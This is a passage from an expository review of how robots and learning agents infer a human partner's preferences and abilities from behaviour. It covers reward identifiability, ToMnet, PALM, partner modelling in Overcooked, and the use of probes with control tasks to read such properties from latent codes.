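An average can differ considerably from what any one person wants. Suppose the training data include many women who take mug A from the high shelf 27% of the time, and that half of them prefer A by 1 and half prefer B by 1. The network will learn to predict a difference of zero and treat each woman as indifferent, although none of them is. If three-quarters preferred A, it would predict a difference of 0.5 in favour of A for all of them. That is the best available guess, but it is based on how common each preference is among the other women.

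The experiments show that behaviour can be far from good performance and still be informative. In one, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the recorded behaviour consisted only of gestures towards the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues scored the result as 1 minus the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that remained. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the recorded behaviour scored zero or less. In a simpler reaching task, the recorded arm circled the mirror image of its goal, yet training on the inferred rewards still gave a score of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards.

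They also reran the 2019 grid test. Their method came close to the maximum for every kind of walker and matched or beat Algorithm 1 in every condition. This suggests that the main obstacle in 2019 was learning a planner and running it in reverse, which a robot with enough labelled examples can avoid.

Training requires many of these labels. The standard set-up for the arm used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labels each, or 12.8 million in total. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score fell to 0.50 on the mirror-image reaching task and 0.02 on the harder pick-and-place version. Labelling each task with the position of its goal worked much better when there were few tasks, but the designer must then know how to describe every goal as a set of numbers. The simulator supplied the labels in all the experiments, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate them from people, for example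 from ratings or facial expressions. To train a kitchen robot this way, someone would already have to know what the residents of the training households wanted.

The guarantee also requires new people to act as the people in training did when they wanted the same thing. If a network were trained only on arms that circle the mirror image of their goal, and a new arm circled the goal itself, the network would send the robot to the wrong side of the table.

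### Watching the same person under different conditions

Economists usually can't label people's wants, so they look for changes in circumstances. Rawat and Rust explain why economists need these changes by counting unknowns. With |A| options in each of |S| situations, a reward function has |S||A| values. A policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one. That is one number too few in every situation, even if the economist knows the person's beliefs and patience.

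One fix is to assume the value of one option in each situation, for example that leaving a tin in the bag is worth zero to the woman. If she chooses according to the logit rule, her choices then determine the other values. But if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though they fit her choices perfectly.

A second environment can do some of this work without such a declaration. For any function h that assigns a number to each situation, the following reward function leads to the same behaviour as the true one, r:

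$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a) - h(s)$$

The discount factor β measures how much the person cares about the future, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The extra terms add h for the situation her action leads to, then subtract the same amount when she acts from there. These additions and subtractions cancel, so they never change which course of action is best.

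But the credits depend on p, which describes where her actions lead. If the kitchen changes so that the same actions have different results, the old credits no longer cancel, and r and r_h predict different behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different p determines the reward function up to a constant. The proof assumes that the person wants the same things in both.

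The mugs give a simpler example. Let w be how much more the woman values A than B, and let c be the effort of reaching the high shelf, measured on the same scale. Her choices when A is on that shelf give w − c = −1, which infinitely many pairs of values satisfy. If on some mornings both mugs are on the counter and she takes A 73% of the time, then w = 1, so c = 2.

This works only if the mug's position affects how much effort it takes to get it, but not how much she likes it. Economists call this assumption an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes a factor, here the mug's position, from one part of the model, her preferences. It would fail if she suspected that any mug left on the counter was dirty, since her choices there would then understate how much she likes A. Moving the mug also makes it easier to notice, so the 2 points may partly reflect attention. A lamp over the high shelf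 would help separate attention from effort, because it makes A easier to see but no easier to reach.

Researchers can handle beliefs in the same way. The woman may leave the top shelf alone because she thinks the robot always fills it. If the robot tells her it won't fill the shelf tonight, that changes her beliefs but presumably not what she wants. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true odds. That assumption is hard to accept when the person has just met the robot. Some of the variation these methods need occurs in ordinary life, and experimenters can create the rest.

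When the goal is obvious, researchers can assume the preferences and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they inferred from the direction of each serve what the player believed about the chances of winning.

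### Fixing the goal and inferring ability

Tisnikar and colleagues use the same reversal to estimate skill. Their method, CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models), describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities. The list for a simulated five-room home has twenty, such as being able to pick things up in the study. The robot is given the shared goal and the reward function. After each task, it draws 500 possible ability lists at random, and a planning program works out what the robot and a partner with each list would do together. The robot keeps the lists whose plans come close to what happened. If most of them include an ability, it concludes that the partner has it.

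With simulated partners in the home, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. But the robot was given a very detailed reward function, which even set the penalty for handling a plate at 1 for the person and 4 for the robot. If a partner who ought to handle the plates leaves them alone, the robot can only infer that the partner is unable to handle them, because it has already ruled out reluctance. It would therefore mistake a woman who simply preferred to leave the plates to the robot for one who couldn't lift them.

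Tisnikar and colleagues then tested the method on people. Fifteen participants each played fifteen rounds of Overcooked, which gave 225 recordings. The experimenters assigned the abilities by blocking certain actions, such as handling vegetables, so they knew the right answers. Players could see the assistant's next move and overrule it.

The original method got 49%, 75% and 46% of the ten abilities wrong for the three kinds of player, while tossing a coin for each ability would get about half wrong. It did badly because it compared each recording with a single optimal plan. A player who fetched the plate before the lettuce, for example, could be playing sensibly without matching that plan, so the robot would reject even the correct list of abilities. The robot typically kept fewer than 10 of the 500 lists per task and often had too little information to update its estimate.

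A revised version, CE-CM-Div, compares each recording with up to 50 different plans for each ability list and keeps the list if any plan comes close. This lowered the errors to 29%, 39% and 27%, a clear improvement. By the paper's description, however, two of the three kinds of player lacked exactly three of the ten abilities, so a robot that assumed everyone could do everything would have been wrong about 30% of the abilities for those players, nearly the same error. The study therefore gives good evidence that assuming optimal partners does harm, but much weaker evidence that the revised method can identify people's abilities.

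A robot also can't predict what a partner will do just from knowing the partner's abilities. In Overcooked with simulated partners, the robot's estimates of those abilities improved with experience, but two of the three partner types kept overruling the robot about as often as before. Many plans were equally good, and ability didn't determine which one the partner would choose.

### What a partner latent could borrow

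All these methods start from the same relation. If c stands for a person's abilities and p for the rest of the planner, then

$$\pi = p_c(R)$$

Methods for learning rewards fix or learn the planner, including the person's abilities, and solve for the reward R. CE-CM fixes R and p and solves for the abilities c. A partner latent is fitted to the policy π with none of these fixed, so the vector can stay the same when the person wants something more but their shoulder is weaker.

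Some of these additions would fit into a partner latent fairly easily. The simplest is a second decoder that predicts rewards for training partners whose wants the designers know. With simulated partners, as in PALM, the designers already have the reward labels. The predictions would still be reliable only for a new user whose wants turn into actions much as the training partners' do. The robot could detect behaviour unlike anything in its data, but it could not detect when a user behaved like the training partners while wanting something different.

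A designer could also give the decoder the position of each mug as a separate input and train on households where the positions vary. The decoder could then predict well in both places only if the vector carried information about both w and c. The robot could use the decoder to predict what the woman would do if both mugs were on the counter, and infer her preference from that prediction, even if the vector's individual numbers stayed as scrambled as before. This would be harder for LILI, which doesn't record the partner's actions.

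The robot could also combine the two directions of inference by estimating what the woman is able to do on recipe evenings, then holding that estimate fixed while it infers what she wants on other evenings. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest modelling abilities and preferences together in future work. Errors in the first estimate can carry over to the second. If the recipes never require the top shelf, the robot will miss the sore shoulder and later mistake it for a preference.

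Extra conditions can expose some false assumptions. If the effort penalty for reaching is 2 at the high shelf and rises evenly with height, it should be 1 at a shelf halfway up, and the woman should take A from there half the time. If she takes it only 20% of the time, at least one assumption is wrong, though we can't tell which from her choices. A result of 50% would support the assumed effort penalty, but it would not test whether she is trying to get what she wants, because the reversed planner and preferences would also predict 50%.

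## Simulated partners whose goals and abilities are known

Experimenters know a simulated partner's goal and limits, so they can check which of these the robot's latent code reflects. With a human partner, they can't look up the true reward function to make this check. The oldest of these experiments, from 2018, are still among the most informative because they varied goals and abilities separately. Several newer systems predict better, but few of their designers have made the same comparison.

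### Agents with and without goals

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet from three neural networks. The character network makes the character embedding by adding up one short vector for each of the agent's past episodes. The mental-state network does something similar with what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The prediction network uses both results and the present situation to predict the agent's next move, the objects it will take and the squares it will visit. Unlike a robot with a partner latent, ToMnet only observes the agent and doesn't cooperate with it. *ToMCAT* (2025) later used the same three networks to model members of a team.

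The agents moved around mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with a few random walls and four coloured objects. In the first experiment the agents had no goals, and each had fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right or staying put, whatever was around it. ToMnet received up to ten single moves by an agent and then predicted its first move in a new maze. A two-number embedding arranged the agents by how often they had made each move. These counts are the ideal summary of such agents because they contain all the information that past moves give about the probabilities.

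These agents' behavior was roughly like habit without a goal, except that human habits depend on the situation and theirs did not. ToMnet's predictions came close to the mathematical optimum, but its embedding did not represent what any of the agents wanted, because they had no goals.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave the agents goals. Each agent earned a reward for reaching one of four objects, and one object usually carried nearly all of the reward. Agents lost 0.01 for every move and 0.05 for walking into a wall, and taking any object ended the episode. The agents planned perfectly. ToMnet again received only one move from each of up to ten earlier mazes, but this time the two numbers it produced for each agent grouped the agents by preferred object. The grouping appeared even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next move.

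This result supports the idea that predictive codes can capture preferences, since ToMnet was not given the agents' preferences. It was also a very easy case, because the agents all faced the same penalties and planned in the same way, so the preferred object was the only thing about an agent worth encoding.

In the next version, 20% of the agents lost 0.5 reward per move. Two extra steps then lost them as much reward as the best object could give, so these agents generally took whichever object was closest. If ToMnet's input showed an agent walking a long way to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would head for orange from anywhere in a new maze. If the input showed the agent taking the green object when green was nearest, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take something nearby again.

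A rough calculation shows why the second agent is harder to read. Suppose that agents with cheap moves always go for their favourite, that agents with expensive moves always take the nearest object, and that the nearest object is equally likely to be any of the four. An agent with cheap moves then takes the nearest object a quarter of the time. After one such episode, the probability that moves are expensive for this agent is

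$$\frac{0.2\times 1}{0.2\times 1+0.8\times 0.25}=0.5$$

After a second it is 0.8. ToMnet therefore had to account for both the penalty for moving and the agent's goal, and it did so sensibly. But the more certain its estimate that the penalty is high, the less it can learn about the agent's favourite, because such an agent will rarely go out of its way to reach it. The same difficulty arises with the woman who takes the mug on the counter because the other is hard to reach.

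### Separating kinds of agent from preferred objects

The next experiment used three kinds of neural network agents, which had learned by trial and error to visit a subgoal and then take their preferred object. Blind agents received only their own last action and reward, with no picture of the maze. The other two kinds saw a 5-by-5 window of squares around them, and only one of these kinds had a memory. The researchers used four preferred objects and ten random seeds for each combination of kind and object, which gave them 120 agents for training ToMnet. They tested it on another 120.

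The character embedding improved ToMnet's predictions of which objects an agent would take. The average loss was 0.36 without a character network, 0.16 with one, and 0.14 with a mental-state network as well. When the researchers shuffled the character embeddings, so that predictions about one agent used another agent's embedding, the loss rose to 0.78. That is much worse than having no embedding, so the prediction network relied heavily on the embedding. However, the shuffle changed the kind of agent and the preferred object together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

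In this experiment, an embedding of two numbers was too small for good predictions. An embedding of eight numbers worked well, but Rabinowitz and colleagues found it difficult to see any structure in it. The eight numbers evidently held useful information about the agents, but people couldn't read it from a plot.

They solved this with an *information bottleneck*, a penalty on the amount of information that passes through the code. Instead of eight definite values, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the eight numbers, and the prediction network receives a random draw from each of the resulting bell curves. Each number adds the following penalty to the training loss:

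$$\beta\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^{2}+\sigma^{2}-1-\ln\sigma^{2}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, because the number is then pure noise, drawn from the same distribution for every agent. A number that describes an agent precisely, say with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a penalty of about 3.8 before it is multiplied by β. The researchers raised β gradually from 0 to 0.01, so by the end of training such a number had to improve the predictions by about 0.04 to offset its penalty.

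With the bottleneck, four of the code's eight numbers became pure noise. Two of the others encoded which of the three kinds an agent belonged to, and the remaining two encoded its preferred object, so a designer could now read ability and preference from different parts of the code.

A standard bell curve looks the same after a rotation that mixes its axes, so its shape alone doesn't explain why the penalty would separate an agent's kind from its preferred object. A likely reason is that the encoder sets a separate spread for each number. A blind agent's behavior reveals its kind but not its preferred object. If different numbers carry the two facts, the encoder can encode the kind precisely and leave the object numbers as noise, which adds no penalty. If every number mixed the two, encoding only the kind would lead to a larger penalty or worse predictions.

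This result depends on the particular population, and a bottleneck may not separate preference from ability elsewhere. In a later experiment, where the agents had different fields of view, the same four preferences took up three axes instead of two.

The bottleneck also separated sighted agents without memory into two clusters. Comparing ToMnet's predictions for the two showed that one cluster went round the mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Nobody had designed this difference, which arose during the agents' own training. A partner latent picks up such quirks as readily as preferences, and a designer who didn't know the true goals might easily confuse the two.

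### Why the blind agents had no visible preference

For blind agents, the numbers that indicated the preferred object reverted to pure noise. Rabinowitz and colleagues explain that these agents cannot express a preference through their behaviour.

Each network was trained to seek one object, and three more versions with different favourites were made by swapping its inputs for different colours. For example, a network trained to seek blue objects sought pink ones when they were presented through its blue input. A blind network has no object inputs to swap, so its four versions follow the same policy, and no amount of observed behaviour would let an encoder distinguish them.

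The researchers' records still list a preferred object for each blind agent. This is a small working example of the three women with the same record at the mug shelf, except that here the encoder's output showed that the preference was uncertain. An ordinary vector of definite values would not have shown this. A household robot with a bottleneck could usefully treat a wide spread as a reason to ask the person what she wants, but a narrow spread would not prove that the robot understood her, because the spread reflects only uncertainty that matters for predicting behaviour.

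### Acting on false beliefs

People also act on outdated beliefs. If somebody moves mug A while the woman is out, she will probably still go to the high shelf, and a robot that assumes she knows where everything is may draw the wrong conclusion about what she wants. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand that people can act on outdated beliefs. Sally leaves a toy in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child is asked where Sally will look.

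Rabinowitz and colleagues built a maze in which an agent saw its preferred blue object, walked away from it to reach a subgoal, and then had to come back. The objects sometimes swapped places when the agent reached the subgoal. If the swap happened within two squares of the agent, the agent could see it and became much less likely to turn back towards the blue object's old spot. If the swap happened further away, the agent's next move didn't change.

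ToMnet, which could see the whole maze, predicted the same pattern, although it distinguished less sharply between what an agent could and couldn't see. It predicted this pattern even after training on mazes in which no swap occurred. Rabinowitz and colleagues credit this to watching competent agents with limited vision, not to anything special in ToMnet's design. A network could also pass much of this test without representing beliefs as such, just by learning that distant squares rarely affect an agent's next move.

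The researchers trained the agents to report explicit beliefs about where each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict those reports. They doubt that this approach will scale in its current form, because it needs other minds' beliefs as training data.

This experiment again used a bottleneck, with agents whose fields of view differed. The code easily distinguished agents that saw 3 by 3 squares from the rest, but it barely distinguished 7 by 7 from 9 by 9, because those agents behaved almost alike. The code arranged the preferred objects in the same way for every field of view, so it represented what an agent could see separately from what the agent wanted. A robot working with a person in a kitchen would need to separate skill from preference in a similar way.

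The cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger, cited in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), criticized ToMnet for needing 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. A baby learning at that rate would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Only a simulator could supply a household robot with that many, and the simulated people would have to resemble the real ones.

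### Simulated patients

PALM applies the same idea to a robot that has to help. He and colleagues tested it on tasks where the robot must find out something only the simulated person knows.

In the reaching task, a robot arm has to move a person, represented by a point on a flat surface, to a hidden target. The target lies at a fixed distance and an unknown angle α. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes with a force of strength k at 90 degrees to the direction of the target:

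$$F = k\left(\cos(\alpha+90^\circ),\ \sin(\alpha+90^\circ)\right)$$

The angle is the person's goal, and k, which varies from 0.5 to 1.5, is how hard they push. Because angles are circular, a perfect map of the goals would be a ring, with a cluster in the middle for the moments before contact, when the robot has no evidence about the goal. PALM's code, plotted in two dimensions, formed such a ring even though PALM predicted only the person's movement. The plot most resembled the expected shape when the penalty had a weight of 0.1.

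He and colleagues judged the ring by eye and reported no measurement of how accurately the angle could be recovered from the code. Their plot was coloured by angle, so it doesn't show whether the code separated the goal from the strength of the push. A designer working with real patients would not know in advance that the codes should form a ring, so could not choose the penalty by looking for one.

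The ring also depends on everyone pushing at the same angle to their target. Suppose some people pushed at 90 degrees to the other side. Someone with a target due east who follows the original rule would push north, and so would someone with a target due west who follows the opposite rule. A code trained to predict movements would group these two people together, and a robot that treated the code as a goal would carry one of them directly away from their target. PALM's simulated people all followed the same rule, so this problem did not arise.

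The itch-scratching task simulates a more lifelike body. The person sits in a wheelchair and can move ten joints in the right arm and upper chest. A robot arm has to find and scratch an itch somewhere on the person's right arm. The experimenters set the itch's position and a penalty on the person's effort. Simulated people with a higher penalty moved less and were more likely to hold the itchy spot out for the robot than to scratch it themselves. The penalty is a rough stand-in for limited ability or lasting tiredness, though it is part of what the simulated person is trying to maximise.

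In both tasks, the robot trained with people whose targets or itches lay in three-quarters of the possible area, and was then tested with people whose targets or itches lay in the remaining quarter. The scores below are rewards relative to an oracle, which scores 1.

| Task | Familiar partners | Unfamiliar partners | Unfamiliar, without action prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
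| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Itch anywhere in the chosen areas | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Itch anywhere, with three levels of effort | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the robot watched an unfamiliar partner for about two and a half minutes and adjusted its encoder and decoder, the scores rose a little, to 0.43 for reaching and between 0.29 and 0.51 for the itch tasks.

The last column, which matters most for the question of preferences, gives the scores of a robot that had the same networks but didn't train to predict the person's movements. It did about as well in the itch tasks, where the scores differ by no more than 0.04 and each is based on three training runs. So something other than action prediction must have taught the encoder most of what the robot needed to know about the itch.

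The rest of PALM's training probably explains why its latent contained information about the itch. The robot learned partly by copying an expert robot that knew where the itch was, and to copy it well, the robot's encoder had to extract clues about the itch from the person's movements. He and colleagues found this copying essential for the itch task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a latent can encode what a person needs when an expert that knows the need supervises the training, but much weaker evidence that learning to predict the person's movements is enough.

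The table's bottom row also suggests that the score falls when partners' behavior has mixed causes. Adding the three effort levels and simulated people from two separate training runs lowered the score with familiar partners from 0.58 to 0.34. Real people surely differ more than this in strength, stamina and willingness to move.

### Comparing PALM with LILI and RILI

PALM did better than LILI and RILI with unfamiliar partners. The comparison appears in graphs, without a table of scores. Only PALM's code formed the ring. He and colleagues suggest that the rewards LILI and RILI predict are too ambiguous, since the robot can infer from a low reward that something went wrong but not what the person was doing.

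With familiar partners in the reaching task, however, all the methods got the partners to their targets. LILI and RILI must have learned enough about the angle to do this, even though their plots showed no ring. A code can therefore contain a goal without forming a ring when plotted. A smooth ring may help with new partners, because it leaves a gap where the missing quarter belongs, but three or four plots are not much evidence for that.

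PALM's lead was smaller in a further test, in which the robot washed a patch of a simulated person's forearm. He and colleagues think this is because the person could turn their arm to bring the patch to the robot. A robot that just kept touching the forearm could then do well without knowing where the patch was. Cooperative people can make it unnecessary for the robot to learn what they want, which makes it harder to judge the latent by the robot's score.

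### Newer simulations

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a robot cook called CECP to play the cooking game Overcooked. Its training partners were saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training to represent beginners, improvers and experts. CECP's encoder learned by predicting the next state of the kitchen. A simple classifier could identify a partner's stage from the encoder's latent code better than chance, and it became more reliable as the game went on. Among 73 human participants, those the classifier placed in the late stage reported the most experience with the game on average, although the match between stage and reported experience was loose.

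Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent captures broad skill level and not a partner's specific intentions. Their design suggests this is because the partners all had the same goal. The paper describes partners with different preferences, but all of them had trained on the same team reward. They differed in competence and in convention, such as whether they went round the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. By contrast, ToMnet's goal-driven agents had equal abilities but different favourites, and the code it learned represented those favourites.

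Other cooking robots sort partners into types whose meaning hasn't been checked. The system in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* automatically groups its partner codes into clusters and assigns a new partner to whichever cluster best predicts that partner's actions. It will therefore put two partners in the same cluster if they act alike, even if they want different things.

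Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, had sixteen simulated partners of different styles and skill levels, so they could have checked whether the robot's codes matched those differences. Instead, they coloured their plots by which of the robot's own routines was active. The plots show very neat clusters, but training rewarded the robot for making each routine's codes similar to one another and different from the rest. The neat clusters are therefore a sign that training worked, but they don't show whether the codes match anything about the partner.

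The most direct successors to ToMnet are models of people walking. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 pedestrians, each with their own favourite destinations, on a campus map of 3,185 locations. Their model, HiVAE, has three layers of latents, named after beliefs, desires and intentions. It predicted destinations far better than a version of ToMnet did. After a quarter of the walk, its Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, was 0.10, against 0.86 for ToMnet.

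Even so, the paper says that HiVAE's latents "lack explicit grounding to actual mental states". In one test that supports this, the researchers changed the pedestrians' preferences considerably, and the score got worse by only about 0.03. That robustness is useful, but it suggests that HiVAE's accuracy did not depend much on representing each pedestrian's preferences, even though one of its layers is named "desire".

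The same group changed its approach in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). The network has one channel for what a pedestrian wants and another for which places the pedestrian believes are open, and the simulator supplies the correct values of both as training labels. The network predicts a destination from only these two channels and the current walk. On combinations of closed places that were not in its training data, it predicted the right destination 51.9% of the time after the full walk. A comparable network trained without the labels reached 41.3%, and one trained with the labels but able to bypass the channels reached 43.6%. In this case, making the network use readable channels went along with better predictions.

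Because the channels have fixed meanings, the researchers could edit one without changing the other. Replacing a pedestrian's desires with a liking for another type of place raised the probability the network gave to places of that type by 14 to 34 percentage points. Marking the expected destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. In a stricter test, the researchers made the same edit to the simulated pedestrian and let it choose again. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new choice in only 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the condition.

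Removing the belief channel changed prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point. A network trained only to predict would therefore have gained almost nothing by tracking beliefs, even though the simulator used them to generate the behaviour. Doering and colleagues do not claim that a network could find these mental states without labels. They point out that real data have no such labels, so a mental state can't be distinguished from something that merely correlates with it.

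Labels help only if they describe what the person wants. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network on intentions supplied by the cooking game, such as the intention to pick up an onion. Picking up an onion is a step in a plan, and even a cook who dislikes onions may intend to do it. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks, comes closer to preferences. It specifies how much force and speed each patient likes, and how much the patient minds repeated poking. It also gives the robot these preferences, so the robot doesn't have to infer them. A good test would be to hide them from the robot and compare its learned code with the true values.

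### When goals and abilities go together

These simulations show that a latent can represent goals, without anyone labelling them, when differences in goals cause the differences in behaviour. They also make goals easier to learn than they would be with people, because the designers chose goals and abilities independently, so a simulated partner's abilities gave no clue to what it wanted. ToMnet's mazes paired every kind of agent with every favourite object equally often, and PALM's hardest itch task paired every effort level with every training area of the arm.

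People's wants and abilities tend to be correlated. Someone with a sore shoulder may come to prefer the mug on the counter, and someone who enjoys cooking usually gets better at it. Suppose half the people in a set of households have sore shoulders, 90% of them prefer mug B, and 90% of the others prefer mug A. A code that recorded only whether each person had a sore shoulder would then predict their favourite mug 90% of the time. On a plot coloured by favourite mug, it would look very much like a code for preferences.

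An information bottleneck could make this worse. If shoulders and favourites were independent and evenly split, each would provide one bit of information. With the 90% link, the favourite adds only 0.47 bits for somebody who already knows about the shoulder. Recording the preference separately would probably improve prediction less, too, so the same penalty would be more likely to remove the preference from the code. The robot would then be wrong about the people who don't fit the pattern, such as the woman with a sore shoulder who still wants mug A.

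Experimenters could test for this using only simulated partners. They would train the encoder on partners whose abilities and preferences are correlated, then test it on partners for whom the correlation is reversed. If the latent encoded the state of the partner's shoulder instead of the preference, the accuracy of preferences decoded from it would fall from 90% to 10%. Neither ToMnet's experiments nor PALM's included such a test.

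## Reading skill and preference out of a latent with probes

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen property, such as skill, from a latent. It gives a score instead of a visual impression like the ring in PALM's plot, and it works on latents with too many dimensions to plot.

Experimenters first freeze the encoder, so that probing can't change the latent. They run the encoder on each partner's history and store the resulting vector z beside a label they know from elsewhere, such as how high the partner can reach. They then fit the probe to some of the partners and test it on others. Most probes are linear:

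$$\hat{y} = w\cdot z + b$$

Here ŷ is the predicted label, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b. The predicted property increases along the direction w in the latent. A linear probe can also separate properties that are mixed in simple ways, such as when the latent holds the sum and difference of caring and reaching.

The score means little without a baseline. If 60% of people prefer mug B, a probe that always predicts "B" is right 60% of the time. Experimenters compare the probe with this constant guess and with the same kind of probe fitted to random numbers or shuffled labels.

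*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) tried to read goals this way. Three simulated agents each had to cover a different landmark, and nobody assigned the landmarks. At each of 25 time steps, a linear probe used one agent's internal state to predict where another agent would finish. The probes were right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did somewhat better on the network's first hidden layer than on the raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to read.

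Agents trained in the ordinary way tended to go to the same landmarks from episode to episode. In one training run, an agent took the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three, so a probe could predict the agent's landmark almost perfectly by always guessing that one. Matiisen and colleagues avoided this problem by probing agents whose order they had shuffled in every training episode.

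They describe the landmark as the other agent's goal, but the label recorded only where that agent ended up. An agent that headed for one landmark, found it occupied and settled for another would be labelled as having aimed for the second. The probes extracted a forecast of behaviour, which is useful but doesn't establish what any agent wanted. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly uses linear probes to look for predictions about surrounding vehicles inside driving networks.

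### When an agent keeps track of its partner's ability

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent would learn to represent its partner's ability without being trained to do so. Their agent plays Overcooked using a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers, which it updates at every time step. It learned from reward for delivering soup, plus some early reward for steps such as putting onions in the pot. It had no decoder and never had to predict its partner.

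The work has two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Each simulated partner has a waiting time between actions for each subtask, so a partner might be quick with onions and slow at serving. The researchers drew the waiting times from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 time steps during training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in later tests. The agent itself always waited 2 time steps. When the researchers made the agent faster, it tended to settle on a way of playing that ignored the partner's abilities.

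Unusually, the agent also decided at every step which subtask its partner worked on. To test whether this mattered, the researchers compared three training conditions. They recorded each agent's memory while it played with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, 20 times per combination, and fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask.

| Training condition | Met varied partners | Could assign the partner's subtask | How well probes read the partner's speed |
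|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Best |
| Single partner | No | Yes | In between |
| No influence | Yes | No | Worst |

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. Their accuracy rose in all three conditions as the agent saw more of its partner, and it rose most for the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign their work. The agent that couldn't assign work had met the same range of partners, and the researchers switched each partner's subtask halfway through so that it could observe both speeds. Its memory still contained less information about speed than that of an agent that had trained with only one partner, probably because knowing a partner's speeds is more useful to an agent that can use them to assign work.

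The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In the full condition, partners spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at, and the team made more soup than teams whose agent had trained with only one partner or had no memory.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the partner in the middle of a 600-step episode without resetting the agent's memory. The first partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and the second was the reverse. Soup production recovered after the swap in all three layouts tested, and the agent had the first partner mostly prepare ingredients and the second mostly serve. When the researchers plotted the agent's memory states, those from after the swap fell roughly in the same place as those from episodes with only the second type of partner. So the memory seems to update to reflect the current partner. About half of this agent's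 training episodes included swaps, and an agent trained without them might adapt less well.

A third experiment removed the agent's view of the kitchen, so it could observe only its own position, direction and held object. Its partners differed in how often they acted at random. An agent trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for one without memory. These scores are less direct evidence than probes, but they suggest that an agent can infer how competent a partner is from the results of their joint work, much as LILI does.

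These findings don't transfer directly to a partner latent, because the agent trained on task reward and not on prediction. Recording that a partner is slow helps an encoder predict the partner's next move, even if the robot can't reassign the work. Many robots train on both reward and prediction, including the robot cook of Zhang and colleagues, whose partners' stage of training could be read from its latent. The same test failed on an agent that had trained only with itself and without the prediction task. Because the two agents differed in both their training partners and the prediction task, the comparison doesn't show which made the difference.

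Mon-Williams and colleagues also gave all the partners the same goal, so no probe could test whether the agent represented preferences. A natural follow-up would be to give the partners different favourite soups and let only some agents choose what to cook. If the result for ability also holds for preferences, the partners' favourites should be easiest to decode from the agents that can choose.

### What a probe can learn by itself

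Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their probes on 16 of the 20 runs with each partner and tested them on the other four, so every partner in the test had also appeared in training. The agent's memory has 128 numbers and there were only 46 partners, so a linear probe could fit almost any set of labels to the partners' average states. A probe could therefore score well by matching each partner to its speed, without finding a general direction for speed.

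This is a fairly small problem in their study because the partners differed only in their two speeds, so recognising a partner amounts to recognising its speeds. People differ in many more ways. A probe trained on Monday's data from the woman in the kitchen could identify her on Tuesday by her left-handedness and so predict that she likes mug A. Comparing the probe with their baseline of random numbers wouldn't reveal this, because random numbers don't identify anyone.

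*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for this kind of memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from a language model's vectors for words. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

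A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Choosing by accuracy would favour the larger probe by 0.1 points, although it could memorise nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe found the property or exploited something spurious.

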